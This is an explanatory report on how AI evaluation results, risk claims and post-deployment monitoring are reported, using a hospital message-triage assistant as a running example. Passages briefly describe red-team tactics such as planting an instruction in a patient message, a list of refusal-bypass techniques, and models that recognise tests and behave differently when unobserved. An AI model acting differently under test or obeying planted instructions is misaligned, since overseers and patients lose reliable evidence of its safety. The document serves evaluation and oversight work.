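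The assistant would probably fail a contract requirement to catch 95% of urgent messages, since even the top of the interval is only 90%. The evidence about older patients is much weaker because they sent only ten urgent messages. The assistant caught six of those, compared with 26 of the 30 from everyone else (87%, with an interval of 70% to 95%). The intervals for the two groups overlap widely, so the lower rate for older patients could reflect a serious weakness or bad luck. To measure a rate of about 80% to within five points, the firm would need roughly 250 urgent messages from older patients alone.

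ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department, recommends reporting an uncertainty interval for almost every evaluation. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%, so one that answers 87 correctly may be no better. Even if two models' intervals overlap, comparing their answers question by question can reveal a difference, provided both answered the same questions.

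The right interval also depends on which kind of accuracy the reader wants to know. NIST's *New Report*, published in February 2026, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. The hospital group wants to know about future messages, so it needs the wider measure, and the intervals above treat the 400 messages as a sample from that wider range. Accuracy on the 400 messages themselves is uncertain only if the assistant might label the same message differently next time.

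This is why the report should state the number of runs. NIST describes two sets of reasoning problems on which a group of models averaged about 83%. On one set, the models' results on a given question were fairly consistent from run to run, but they did much better on some questions than on others. On the other set, results on the same question varied more between runs. Nurses may be able to learn what kind of message to look out for if the assistant misses the same eight messages on every run, but not if it misses a different eight each time. For weapons tests, McCaslin and colleagues recommend reporting the best run as well as the average, because one dangerous answer may be enough to do harm.

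The intervals do not account for differences between the test set and the hospital's queue. Suppose only 2% of the hospital's messages are urgent. At the rates in the table, the assistant would catch 16 of the 20 urgent messages in every thousand and wrongly mark about 54 others urgent. Fewer than a quarter of the messages at the front of the queue would then be urgent, yet the share of correct labels would rise to 94%. The hospital group can do this calculation only if the firm reports results for urgent and routine messages separately. The intervals also do not account for mistakes in the nurses' labels or for messages about children, which the test did not include.

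### From a benchmark's name to a particular score

The 93% and the 80% come from the same model and the same test, so "the assistant's score" could mean either. Published benchmark results are often ambiguous in this way. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that gives each score an explicit path with up to five levels: a family of related benchmarks, a composite that combines several benchmarks, the individual benchmark, a split (a subset of the benchmark's questions), and the metric.

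One example is the claim that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 99.4% on MATH, a set of mathematics problems. A full description of that result has five levels: the MATH family, a composite by the testing company Artificial Analysis, the MATH-500 benchmark, its advanced mathematics questions, and accuracy as the metric. The claim mentions only the first. Three organisations have reported GPT-5's results on MATH-500, with scores from 84.7% to 98.9%. The 99.4% is higher than all of them, and a reader who knew only that it was a score "on MATH" could not find out why.

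For the hospital, the benchmark is the firm's set of 400 messages. One result is the share of all messages labelled correctly, and another is the share of urgent messages caught. A purchaser comparing two vendors should check that their figures use the same benchmark, the same group of messages and the same measure, because one vendor's 93% for all messages can look better than another's 88% for urgent ones.

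The path is part of a broader reporting framework, which Reuel and colleagues derived from a review of 52 papers and refined through interviews with 12 people who produce or use evaluations. The framework covers an evaluation's design and preparation, the run itself, and the storage, upkeep and publication of the results. It includes some matters that STREAM barely covers, such as whether other people can get the test data and who maintains the benchmark.

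### Something to compare the score with

Readers need a comparison to judge a score, because a system that catches only 80% of urgent messages may still be better than the alternative. STREAM requires a comparison, preferably with people. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, which showed that it had improved. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, which are much more useful for judging danger. Gemini beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. In one case, however, the experts had taken a harder version of the test, so the comparison favored the model.

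STREAM requires details about the people as well as their score because of that kind of mismatch. A report should state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the testers recruited and motivated them, how long they had and what they could look up. A nurse with five minutes per message and a quiet room would set a higher standard than one at the end of a night shift. The hospital group mainly needs a comparison with the second nurse, because her conditions are closer to the work the assistant would support.

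The two nurses who labelled the test messages sometimes disagreed. Judged against the first nurse's labels, the second nurse caught only 28 of the 40 urgent messages, four fewer than the assistant. Some of the assistant's eight misses may therefore be messages on which competent nurses would disagree. The firm could check this by asking a senior clinician to review those eight, and the outcome would be worth reporting.

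If a comparison with people is too expensive or would not be informative, STREAM requires the developer to explain why and provide an alternative. For example, the developer of a less capable model can show that a leading model scores higher. McCaslin and colleagues warn that such comparisons can make each new model look acceptable beside the last while the absolute level of danger keeps rising.

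### Overlap between training and test data

None of STREAM's criteria explicitly covers contamination, which means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the model's training data. A contaminated model can score well by reproducing memorized answers. The omission is surprising, because a reader can't detect contamination from the score. Reuel and colleagues include contamination in their framework, but their software so far records it only in a free-text field on limitations. They list a dedicated field among their next priorities.

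To reduce the problem, ISED proposes keeping a large part of any test set unpublished. If a model does much better on the public questions than on the private ones, it has probably seen the public ones before. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a programme that NIST announced in July 2026 tests models on data that their developers cannot see.

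The company that trained the original model is unlikely to have used the firm's test messages, because they were never public. Overlap between the training and test data is more likely to come from the firm itself. If a patient wrote three times about the same rash and the firm divided its messages at random, two of them could be in the training data and the third in the test. The firm should divide the messages by patient, or preferably by clinic, and report which method it used. It should also disclose whether it used the test messages to choose between versions of the assistant, a step engineers call validation.

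### Red-teaming and studies with people

Red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail, produces a list of failures rather than a percentage. The firm's testers might put a mention of chest pain in the last line of a very long message, describe a stroke in slang, or add an instruction telling the assistant to mark the message urgent. Suppose they find six ways to make the assistant fail. That count doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many other ways exist or how often patients would write like that. The count also depends on the testers' effort, since a second week might turn up six more.

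A red-teaming report should describe the testers' skills, time and access, what they tried, what they counted as a failure, and which safeguards were on. It should also describe the failures they found, although developers may have to keep some details from the public. A finding of "no serious problems" is much weaker evidence of safety after an afternoon's testing than after several months. STREAM is not designed for red-teaming, but its criterion on safeguards includes how much effort testers put into bypassing them. In one of its sample answers, a fictional team lists 47 techniques for bypassing a model's refusals.

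In an uplift study, some participants do a task with an AI model, others do it without, and the researchers compare the results. The hospital might have half its nursing teams use the assistant for a month while the others read messages in order of arrival. The main outcome would be how long urgent messages wait. The wait could be shorter than one would expect from the 80% if nurses still read the remaining messages promptly, or longer if they stop worrying about anything marked "not urgent".

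McCaslin and colleagues left uplift studies out of the criteria, but they interviewed people who had run such studies and published some provisional advice. Reports should describe how researchers recruited the participants, how much experience with AI the participants had, and what training they received. They should also explain how the researchers kept the groups apart, which is difficult when the comparison group can use AI at home or encounters it in an ordinary search engine. In the hospital, a nurse who worked on both kinds of team could carry habits from one to the other. Small studies are still useful if the report states which effects they were too small to detect.

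*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites interviews with 16 people who had run such trials, in fields from biosecurity to education. They described a tension between the assumptions behind controlled trials and AI, because models and users' skills both change quickly. SPIRIT-AI, a guideline for planning clinical trials of AI, partly addresses this problem by requiring researchers to specify in advance how they will handle updates to the system.

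The firm could draw on other medical guidelines. *Frontier Lag* (2026) lists DECIDE-AI for early studies of tools that support clinical decisions, STARD-AI for studies of diagnostic accuracy and TRIPOD-LLM for prediction tools that use language models. DECIDE-AI seems the closest fit for a month's trial on the wards, because the nurses would still make the decisions.

Researchers can use these methods together, but it is hard to combine the results into one measure. According to GovCIO's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, NIST's ARIA programme uses model testing, red-teaming and field testing, partly to find effects that developers did not expect. NIST has built a combined measure from a pilot of the programme, but is still working out how to carry the uncertainty in each part through to the result. Until someone solves that problem, the firm would do better to report its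 test score, red-teaming failures and trial results separately.

### Is this too much to ask?

A developer might reasonably object that all this takes too long. A frontier system card can cover dozens of tests, often written up under pressure before a release, and a small firm may have nobody whose job is documentation. Reuel and colleagues share part of this concern, arguing that checklists take a lot of concentration, require teams to enter the same information repeatedly and have not been widely adopted in the past. They also found in an audit that most published results lack even basic settings.

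Reporting against STREAM takes less work than the number of criteria suggests. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template in which developers describe the model versions, safeguards and usual elicitation once for all their tests. Many of the remaining entries need only a sentence or two. Several of the most demanding items are optional in practice, because developers can disclose some gaps in their testing instead of filling them. For example, a developer that never compared its automated grader with human graders can still get full marks for that criterion by admitting this and briefly explaining why.

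*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) proposes a shorter format, with a concise summary for each evaluation. It is separate from the similarly named Evaluation Cards. ISED adds that the amount of disclosure should depend on the possible harm. For example, an assistant that sorts patients' messages should come with more disclosure than one that sorts holiday photographs.

Reuel and colleagues would rather have software gather much of the information. Their system collects basic facts about each model, records from common testing programs, and benchmark descriptions that a language model has extracted from papers and online catalogues. It matches different names for the same model and displays whatever it finds, so a partly filled card is still useful. One drawback is that the automated checks on benchmark descriptions look for false statements but not missing ones. Reuel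 and colleagues also worry that developers will present a complete card as proof of a good test.

Extraction can only use recorded information. The firm's testing software could automatically save the version number, the settings, the number of runs and every label, and calculate the intervals from them. But someone at the firm would have to write down that two nurses had disagreed about 24 messages, and why the firm kept those messages in the test.

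## How do test results become a statement about risk?

The assistant missed eight of 40 urgent messages in the firm's test, but that result doesn't show whether the hospital group's patients would be safe. To judge that, the firm and the hospital group have to work out how a missed message could hurt a patient, how many misses they can tolerate, how many the safeguards catch, what risk remains, and who has the authority to accept it.

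### From a score to a decision

The path to harm is the chain of events that leads from a model's behaviour to an injury or loss. Suppose a patient having a stroke writes that one arm "feels a bit heavy". The assistant marks the message "not urgent", the nurses open other messages first, and treatment starts too late. By writing this path down, the hospital can see that the important figure is the share of urgent messages missed, not the headline 93%. It can also see where the harm could be prevented, for example by the word rule or by a nurse who opens the message in time.

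The threshold is the result at which the decision would change. The hospital's contract sets it at 95% of urgent messages, before either side has seen a score.

Frontier developers often define thresholds as abilities instead. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, has two levels. OpenAI does not release a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced Astra, the company's first Critical model. With suitable tools and access, Astra can find previously unknown security flaws and develop attacks on many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction.

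No single score corresponds to an ability like that, so the developer also has to decide which test results would demonstrate it, which leaves room for judgment after the results are in. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, describes a test of whether the model could run a campaign to manipulate people. A variant without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (so easy that it couldn't distinguish between strong models) and used simulated people as targets. Both objections are reasonable, but the one about simulated people would apply equally to a reassuring score, so a reader should check whether Anthropic raised it before running the test.

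The next step is to measure what the safeguards add. Suppose the firm ran its test with the word rule off, then again with it on, and the rule caught five of the eight missed messages. The whole system would then catch 37 of 40, or 92.5%, with a 95% interval of 80% to 97%. This figure holds only while the rule is working. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of Anthropic's report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier (software that screens for dangerous content) and then revised upward its past rating of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

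Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards. Since risk combines probability and consequences, a useful statement of residual risk needs both, and a one-word rating gives neither. Alignment risk, for example, is the danger that a model acts against its developer's intentions. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of an earlier system card because the summary gave the model's alignment risk as "low" while the main text gave it as "very low". Someone who read only the summary had no figure that could have revealed the mistake.

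Finally, a person or body has to accept or refuse the residual risk, and the record should name them. Under OpenAI's framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. These arrangements may change. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. In the hospital case, the firm decides whether to sell the assistant, and the hospital group separately decides whether to use it.

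### STREAM's criteria for interpreting results

The sixth category of STREAM covers this reasoning in five criteria, which a developer may answer once for a whole report.

First, McCaslin and colleagues want developers to state their conclusions about how capable and how risky the model is, and what they did as a result. For full marks, a developer must also explain how much each test contributed to those conclusions and describe any other important evidence. In the sample answer, a fictional company treats a study of novices as its primary evidence and a multiple-choice benchmark as supporting evidence, because academic questions may not capture practical skill. If the company had used a simple rule, such as "three of five tests", it could have just stated the rule.

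Developers must also describe the evidence that would have changed their conclusion. For full marks, they must disclose whether they pre-registered it, publicly or with a credible third party. Before testing, the fictional company gave two government institutes a list of five conditions and committed to raising the model's risk level if the model met any three. A developer may still change its interpretation later if it acknowledges the change. The hospital's condition would be that the assistant fails if it misses more than two of the 40 urgent messages.

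People often find ways to get more out of a model after its release, so under the criterion on predictions, developers should estimate how much its performance could improve over the next three to six months and what that would mean for the risk. If they plan to release the model openly, they must also make predictions for the next 12 to 24 months. For full marks, they must also give a tentative estimate of when a model in the same family might reach the next threshold, so that others have time to prepare.

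Developers should also report how long the relevant staff had to consider the results before release. McCaslin and colleagues note that some past releases allowed only a few hours or days, which they regard as a sign of hurried risk management. An approximate number of days is enough for full marks.

The last criterion is whether any notable uncertainties or disagreements arose. Developers can put disagreement on record by publishing the reviews. Anthropic (2025) did this with a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4, which included reviews by an internal team and by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

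A developer that pre-registered nothing can still earn the full point if it says so and describes what would have changed its conclusion. That seems right for a reporting standard, but a reader should give much more weight to a conclusion that could have failed a test specified in advance.

### One risk claim from September 2026

In the executive summary of its September card, Anthropic rates the risk from automated AI research and development as "low". The card updates a 186-page Risk Report that Anthropic published in August, so readers need both documents to follow the reasoning.

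*Autonomy Threat Models*, by hugobowne, summarises a path to harm that Anthropic documented in a card of April 2026. AI systems might fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, first-rate research teams. If they did this for AI research, each advance could speed up the next, and capabilities might grow too fast for anyone to manage.

Anthropic also published the threshold before the September card. In the August report, according to the trade outlet SiliconANGLE, it is "a doubling of the pace of progress" compared with the rate before AI began to help. This is clearer than many thresholds, but hard to measure. Anthropic can observe the current pace of its research, but it has to estimate how fast the same research would have gone without AI.

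The results are partly documented. In the summary, Anthropic states that the model remains well below its human researchers and engineers, that the model's effect on research speed is in line with current trends, and that METR's tests were consistent with the rating. The August report was less reassuring. Webull, an investment platform, reports that Anthropic said AI had made its research significantly faster, though probably not twice as fast. Anthropic had also become less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate.

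The remaining evidence is softer, and outsiders have already criticized some of it. METR (2026) reviewed the corresponding section of Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One piece of evidence was a survey on the use of Anthropic's models. METR thought it revealed little about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately. METR also thought the argument left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. In an updated review, METR noted that the report relied heavily on non-public evidence, including internal test suites and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

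METR questioned whether the published argument justified the rating. That does not show that the risk was high, and METR's later tests agreed with the rating in September. But a reader who has only the public documents cannot see how Anthropic got from its measurements to its judgment that the pace has not doubled. This matters more now because NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) mentions a further report, from November, on how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's work.

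The September summary doesn't show how much the "low" rating depends on safeguards. Anthropic's February report has a separate section on mitigations for this risk, but both of the company's own reasons in the summary concern what the model can do. The summary also gives no probability for the residual risk.

Anthropic made Fable 5.1 generally available with extra safeguards and gave only vetted users direct access to Mythos 5.1, but the summary does not name the person or body that accepted the risk. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not done so.

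The path to harm and the threshold are thus the best-documented parts of this claim. The weakest part is the evidence that the model remains below the threshold. Because the best tests are saturated, a reader should look for the measurement that would make Anthropic conclude that the pace had doubled.

### Safety cases

In a safety case, a developer sets out this whole chain of reasoning as one argument. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as "structured, defensible arguments" that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries have used them for much longer.

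*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case into four components: objectives, arguments that the system meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. The hospital's objective might be that no urgent message waits more than eight hours. The argument would be that the assistant and the word rule put most urgent messages at the front of the queue, and that nurses open the rest in time. The evidence would be the test results and a log of when nurses opened each message. The scope would be messages in English from adult patients, sorted by version 2.1.

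The simplest safety argument for a frontier model is that it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, and tests for dangerous abilities can support this. Once a model has such an ability, its developer must argue that safeguards are effective or that the model will not use the ability to cause harm, both of which are harder to demonstrate. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra lacks dangerous cyber skills. The argument from inability was never available to the hospital, because its assistant causes harm when it performs its task poorly.

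Developers also argue that a new model is low-risk by comparing it with one they have already assessed. In July 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the model as no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had assessed as very low. This saves work, but it makes the newer claim depend on the older one. By September, Anthropic rated the alignment risk of its latest model as low instead of very low, mainly because recent incidents had made it less certain. Anyone relying on the July comparison should check whether Anthropic still stands by its rating of Fable 5.

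OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). Its initial guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and the investigation of incidents of model misbehaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation, because new and complex behaviour emerges as AI becomes more capable.

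On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases into the company's process. A model now has to pass one review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. The emphasis shifts from containing the model during research to testing its alignment and monitoring its behaviour during staff use, and then to preventing large-scale misuse.

These reviews improve on a single check before release, because a model can do damage inside a company too. But the new process came only seven weeks after the "aspirational" description, so the name does not guarantee the rigour an aviation engineer would expect. The developer also writes the argument and has an interest in its conclusion. A reader should look for the objections the developer considered, and for evidence that would have defeated the case. McCaslin and colleagues regard safety cases as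 an excellent example of connecting evidence to conclusions, but they do not expect this much detail in an ordinary model report.

### Two weak inferences

"The test found no danger" often turns into "there is no danger" somewhere between the technical report and the press release. How much a clean result means depends on how likely the test was to find a problem that existed. If p is the probability of a serious flaw before the test, and d is the chance that the test would reveal it, then the probability of a flaw after a clean result is:

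p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

This assumes that the test never raises a false alarm. Suppose the hospital group thinks there is an even chance that the assistant has a serious flaw, and that the firm's red team would find such a flaw 60% of the time if it existed. If the team finds nothing, the probability of a flaw falls from 50% to about 29%, which is a meaningful drop but far from proof that there is no flaw. In practice nobody knows d precisely, so readers need to know about the testers' skill, time and access.

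The other weak inference is from how a model behaves in tests to how it behaves in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model designed to work on its own for long periods. During limited use inside the company, the model behaved in unwanted ways that pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the behaviour it had seen and added monitoring before restoring limited access. It concluded that test conditions will never perfectly match actual use.

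The mismatch is worse if a model can recognise a test, because it may then behave differently when it is not being tested. Good behaviour under test is then weaker evidence, and d, the chance of revealing a flaw, falls in the formula. If d drops from 60% to 30%, the probability of a flaw after a clean result is about 41% instead of 29%. Running more tests of the same kind may not help much, since the model could recognise those as well. A developer should therefore report any signs that the model recognised its tests, and support its conclusion with evidence from actual use.

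The hospital's assistant is unlikely to have this problem, but the nurses might, because they may open the unmarked messages more promptly during a trial they know about than they would a year later.

### The hospital's residual-risk statement

At 92.5%, the system falls short of the contract's 95%. The hospital group could reject the assistant, ask the firm to improve it, or accept it for limited use and record why. Suppose it chooses a trial in two adult clinics that together receive about a thousand messages a week, 20 of them urgent. Its statement might read:

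> Two adult clinics will use version 2.1 of the assistant, with the word rule on, to decide which messages nurses open first. Of about 20 urgent messages a week, the system will probably leave one or two unmarked, and possibly as many as four. This estimate is based on only 40 urgent test messages. Nurses must open every message within eight hours, seven days a week, but the hospital group has not yet measured how often they do. An unmarked message could wait eight hours, or longer if nurses fall behind. For a patient with a stroke or sepsis, such a delay could cause death or permanent disability. Without the word rule, the assistant caught only six of ten urgent messages from patients over 75, who may therefore face a higher risk. The firm has not tested the assistant on messages about children, and the clinics will keep these out of its queue. The system did not meet the 95% requirement.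 The medical director has accepted the residual risk for a three-month trial only, and will stop the trial if an urgent message waits more than eight hours.

The firm could not have written this statement alone. It can supply the miss rate, but only the hospital group knows how many urgent messages arrive and how long an unmarked one waits.

The statement gives the absolute risk. The medical director also needs the marginal risk, which is how much the assistant changes the risk compared with opening messages in order of arrival. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for covering both in its August report. At the rates in the firm's test, the assistant would move about 70 of every thousand messages to the front, 16 of them urgent, and the word rule would move a few more. An urgent message that the system missed would fall behind only those messages, so it should wait only slightly longer than it does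 now. The larger danger is that nurses come to trust the "not urgent" label and leave the rest of the queue for later.

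## What should be recorded and disclosed once a model is in use?

The firm tested the assistant on a fixed set of 400 messages, but new messages will arrive every day during the hospital group's three-month trial. Patients may discover that the words "chest pain" get a quick reply and start using them for a pulled muscle. The portal's supplier may install an update that removes line breaks. A flu outbreak may bring kinds of messages that were rare in the test set.

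*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report also known as AI 800-4, explains why tests before release are not enough. Testers mostly work under controlled conditions, which leave out much of the variety of real use. Many models can respond differently to the same input, so one good answer doesn't guarantee the next. Benchmarks of a model alone also leave out the rest of the system. The report defines post-deployment monitoring broadly, as any kind of measurement after a system has gone into at least partial operation, such as a continuous log or a single field study.

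### Six kinds of monitoring

Rao and colleagues divide monitoring into six categories. The measures and records below are invented for the hospital.

| Category | Question | A measure | What to record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Urgent messages left unmarked | The count, with a nurse's own judgment of each message |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Time from a message's arrival to its label | Delays and outages, and how nurses worked during them |
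| Human factors | Do people understand the system and get good results from it? | How long unmarked messages wait | Opening times, and labels that nurses overruled |
| Security | Can it withstand attacks and misuse? | Messages containing instructions to the assistant | How many there were, and whether they changed the label |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws, standards and rules? | Messages about children that enter the queue despite the group's ban | Each breach, its cause and the correction |
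| Large-scale impacts | What wider effects does it have on people? | Emergency visits by the clinics' patients | Visits before and after the trial began, by age group |

The categories overlap, but each can reveal problems that the others don't. If the assistant kept catching the same share of urgent messages but unmarked ones waited six hours to be opened instead of two, the functionality figures would look fine. Only the opening times would show that patients were worse off.

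The categories come from three online workshops in April and May 2025 and a review of 87 papers. Rao and colleagues started with 23 papers and drafted the categories with some help from three language models. They revised the draft after hearing from participants, and two reviewers then sorted the participants' remarks. Their report gives the total attendance as over 250, but its figures for the separate workshops (33, 26 and 157) add up to 216. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes. A study like this can show what practitioners worry about, but not how common each problem is.

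Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop remarks than of the literature, while the papers focused more on security. Rao and colleagues suggest that researchers may have neglected human factors. That would be a problem for the hospital group, because its residual risk depends heavily on what nurses do with the messages the assistant leaves unmarked.

### What gets in the way

Participants complained that they had no trusted standards for monitoring. They often did not know what to measure, or what to do when a monitor flagged something odd. Metrics also tend to be specific to one use, which makes it hard to build a tool that works for everyone. Many teams also lack "ground truth", meaning correct answers to compare with the system's output. These answers may arrive late, cost too much or not exist. The hospital group can get ground truth because a nurse eventually reads every message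 and can record whether it was urgent.

Developers and deployers also share information poorly, and participants saw few incentives to report incidents. The hospital group's contract could address part of this by requiring the group to send the firm a monthly count of missed messages, and the firm to warn the group about faults that other customers had found.

Privacy limits what they can exchange. The most useful log of the assistant's errors would contain patients' own words, and the times and details of messages could identify someone even if names were removed. Some developers publish aggregate data instead. Rao and colleagues mention Clio, Anthropic's tool for finding patterns across many conversations, and a study of ChatGPT use by Chatterji and colleagues. Such reports can show what people use a system for, but Clio can't establish for certain what a user intended, and the patterns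 it finds may not hold for other systems. Chat data also can't show a system's full effects on society. The hospital group would face a similar trade-off if it published error counts by clinic and age group, since a count of one might identify a patient.

There is less public information about misuse. Rao and colleagues cite research that found little information on how developers respond when users break their policies, or whether those users can appeal. A useful misuse report would include the number of violations found, how the developer looked for them and what it did about them. Without knowing how the developer looked, readers can't tell whether a rise from 100 cases to 200 reflects more misuse or a better search.

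The workshops also did not settle who should monitor a system and who should fix it. The hospital group might assume that the firm is watching for missed messages, while the firm assumes that the nurses would complain about them. Complaints are a poor substitute for monitoring, and one participant warned that people tend to ignore pop-up surveys or answer them only when they are unhappy.

### A monitoring record

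A monitoring record should let a reader see what someone measured, what would have caused concern and what happened next. For four weeks of the trial, the hospital group's record might look like this:

| Entry | The hospital group's record |
|---|---|
| Metric | Urgent messages that the system left unmarked |
| Sample | All 4,020 messages to the two clinics. The nurse who opened each message judged whether it was urgent. A second nurse, who could not see the label, judged 200 of them again. |
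| Period | 5 October to 1 November 2026 |
| Result | 11 of 81 urgent messages (14%, with a 95% interval of 8% to 23%) |
| Alert threshold | More than 10 in four weeks |
| Owner | The clinics' nurse manager, who can switch the assistant off |
| Action taken | The manager reviewed the 11 messages on 3 November and found that the portal had cut off the last lines of four. The portal's supplier fixed this on 6 November. |
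| Change log | 6 November: the portal now passes on complete messages. The assistant (version 2.1) and the word rule are unchanged. |
| Last updated | 9 November 2026 |

The threshold of 10 is a compromise between catching a change early and avoiding false alarms. In the firm's test, the assistant and the word rule together missed three of 40 urgent messages. At that rate, they would miss about six in four weeks at the clinics, and chance alone would push the count above 10 in roughly one four-week period out of 25. If the miss rate doubled, the count would pass 10 only about two times in three, so the group could go a month without noticing. Before the first results arrive, the group should record why it chose 10.

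The template by Amironesei and Dunietz has no specific field for an alert threshold or the response to an alert. Its change log can include the reasons and evidence for a change, but it covers only the model. The portal repair would therefore not belong there, even though the portal had contributed to four of the 11 misses. The hospital group should log changes to the whole system, including any from the company that provides the downloadable model.

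Amironesei and Dunietz also recommend that documents with post-release results clearly show the date of their last update. Without that date, a reader in December could not tell whether the group had found no problems since 1 November or had stopped looking.

### No severe errors in 3,000 messages

Suppose the trial goes well and the hospital group extends the assistant to all its adult clinics, which together receive 50,000 messages a month. The group defines a severe error as an unmarked message from someone who needed an ambulance. Senior nurses review 3,000 messages chosen at random. They find four urgent messages that the system missed, but no severe errors.

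It would be tempting to report that the assistant makes no severe errors. But if p is the true rate of severe errors, the chance of finding none in n messages is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean sample would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. For 3,000 messages the upper bound is 0.1%, or about 50 severe errors a month among 50,000 messages.

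Fifty severe errors a month is the upper bound, and the true number could be zero. But a sample with no severe errors does not show that the system makes none. If the system made ten a month, a random sample of 3,000 would still contain none of them about 55% of the time. The upper bound assumes that the reviewers recognise every severe error. If they recognised only 80%, it would rise to about 62 a month.

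To bring the bound down to five a month, the nurses would have to review 30,000 messages and find no severe errors. It would take less work to look where severe errors are most likely. The group could check whether patients who arrived at its emergency departments by ambulance had written to a clinic the day before. This could find errors that a random sample would miss, but it would not give an overall rate, because some patients go to other hospitals. The group should do both and report them separately. For the random sample, it should report "none in 3,000, with an upper bound of about 50 a month".

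### A change that the usual alarm misses

Workshop participants found drift in a model's inputs or performance hard to detect, and one asked how to tell when a model has become stale. A common measure of drift in inputs is the population stability index (PSI), which compares the current mix of cases with an earlier one:

PSI = Σ (aᵢ − eᵢ) × ln(aᵢ / eᵢ)

Here eᵢ is the earlier share of cases of type i, and aᵢ is the current share. By a common rule of thumb, a population stability index (PSI) below 0.1 needs no action.

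Suppose the group's heart clinic gets many more urgent messages than the two trial clinics. Normally 10% are urgent, as in the firm's test set, but during a cold winter the share rises to 15%:

PSI = (0.15 − 0.10) × ln(0.15/0.10) + (0.85 − 0.90) × ln(0.85/0.90) ≈ 0.023

This is far below 0.1, so no alarm goes off. But without the word rule, the assistant misses one urgent message in five, so it now misses 30 urgent messages in every 1,000 messages instead of 20. Its share of correct labels falls only slightly, from 93% to about 92%. The PSI would reach 0.1 only when about 21% of messages were urgent, and by then the number of misses would have more than doubled.

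In practice the alarm could be even weaker. If the hospital group's software tracked only the assistant's labels, it would record a rise in the share marked urgent from 13% to about 17%, which gives a PSI of about 0.01.

The hospital group has enough data to notice the change, because in a batch of 1,000 messages a share of 10% would typically vary by only about one percentage point through chance, and the rise is five points. But the usual PSI threshold is based on how much the mix of messages shifts, not on how much harm the shift causes. The group would do better to set an alert on missed urgent messages per 1,000, and keep the PSI for features that nobody checks by hand, such as message length. In this case the remedy is probably more nurses, since the assistant is no worse at recognising urgent messages than before.

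### What an incident record contains

Incident records describe single events rather than the rates that monitoring produces. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), proposes a common format for them. It defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm. The harm may be to people's health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. The paper uses the term "hazard" for an event that could plausibly have led to an incident.

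It is an incident if the system leaves a stroke patient's message unmarked, a nurse opens it nine hours later, and the patient suffers permanent weakness. If the nurse had happened to open the message after ten minutes, the same failure would have been a hazard. However, Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, use "incident" both for events that caused harm and for those that could have.

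The OECD format has 29 criteria, which Perset and colleagues selected from 88 candidates in four existing frameworks and databases. Seven are mandatory. For the stroke case, the hospital group might fill them in like this:

| Mandatory criterion | The hospital group's entry |
|---|---|
| Title | Delayed response to a patient's message about a stroke |
| Description | What the patient wrote, which label the message got, and when a nurse opened it |
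| Link between the AI system and the incident | Contributing factor. Nurses also missed the eight-hour limit. |
| Submitter | The medical director, for the organisation that deployed the system |
| Supporting material | Extract from the message log, without the patient's name |
| Severity | Serious incident |
| Type of harm | Physical |

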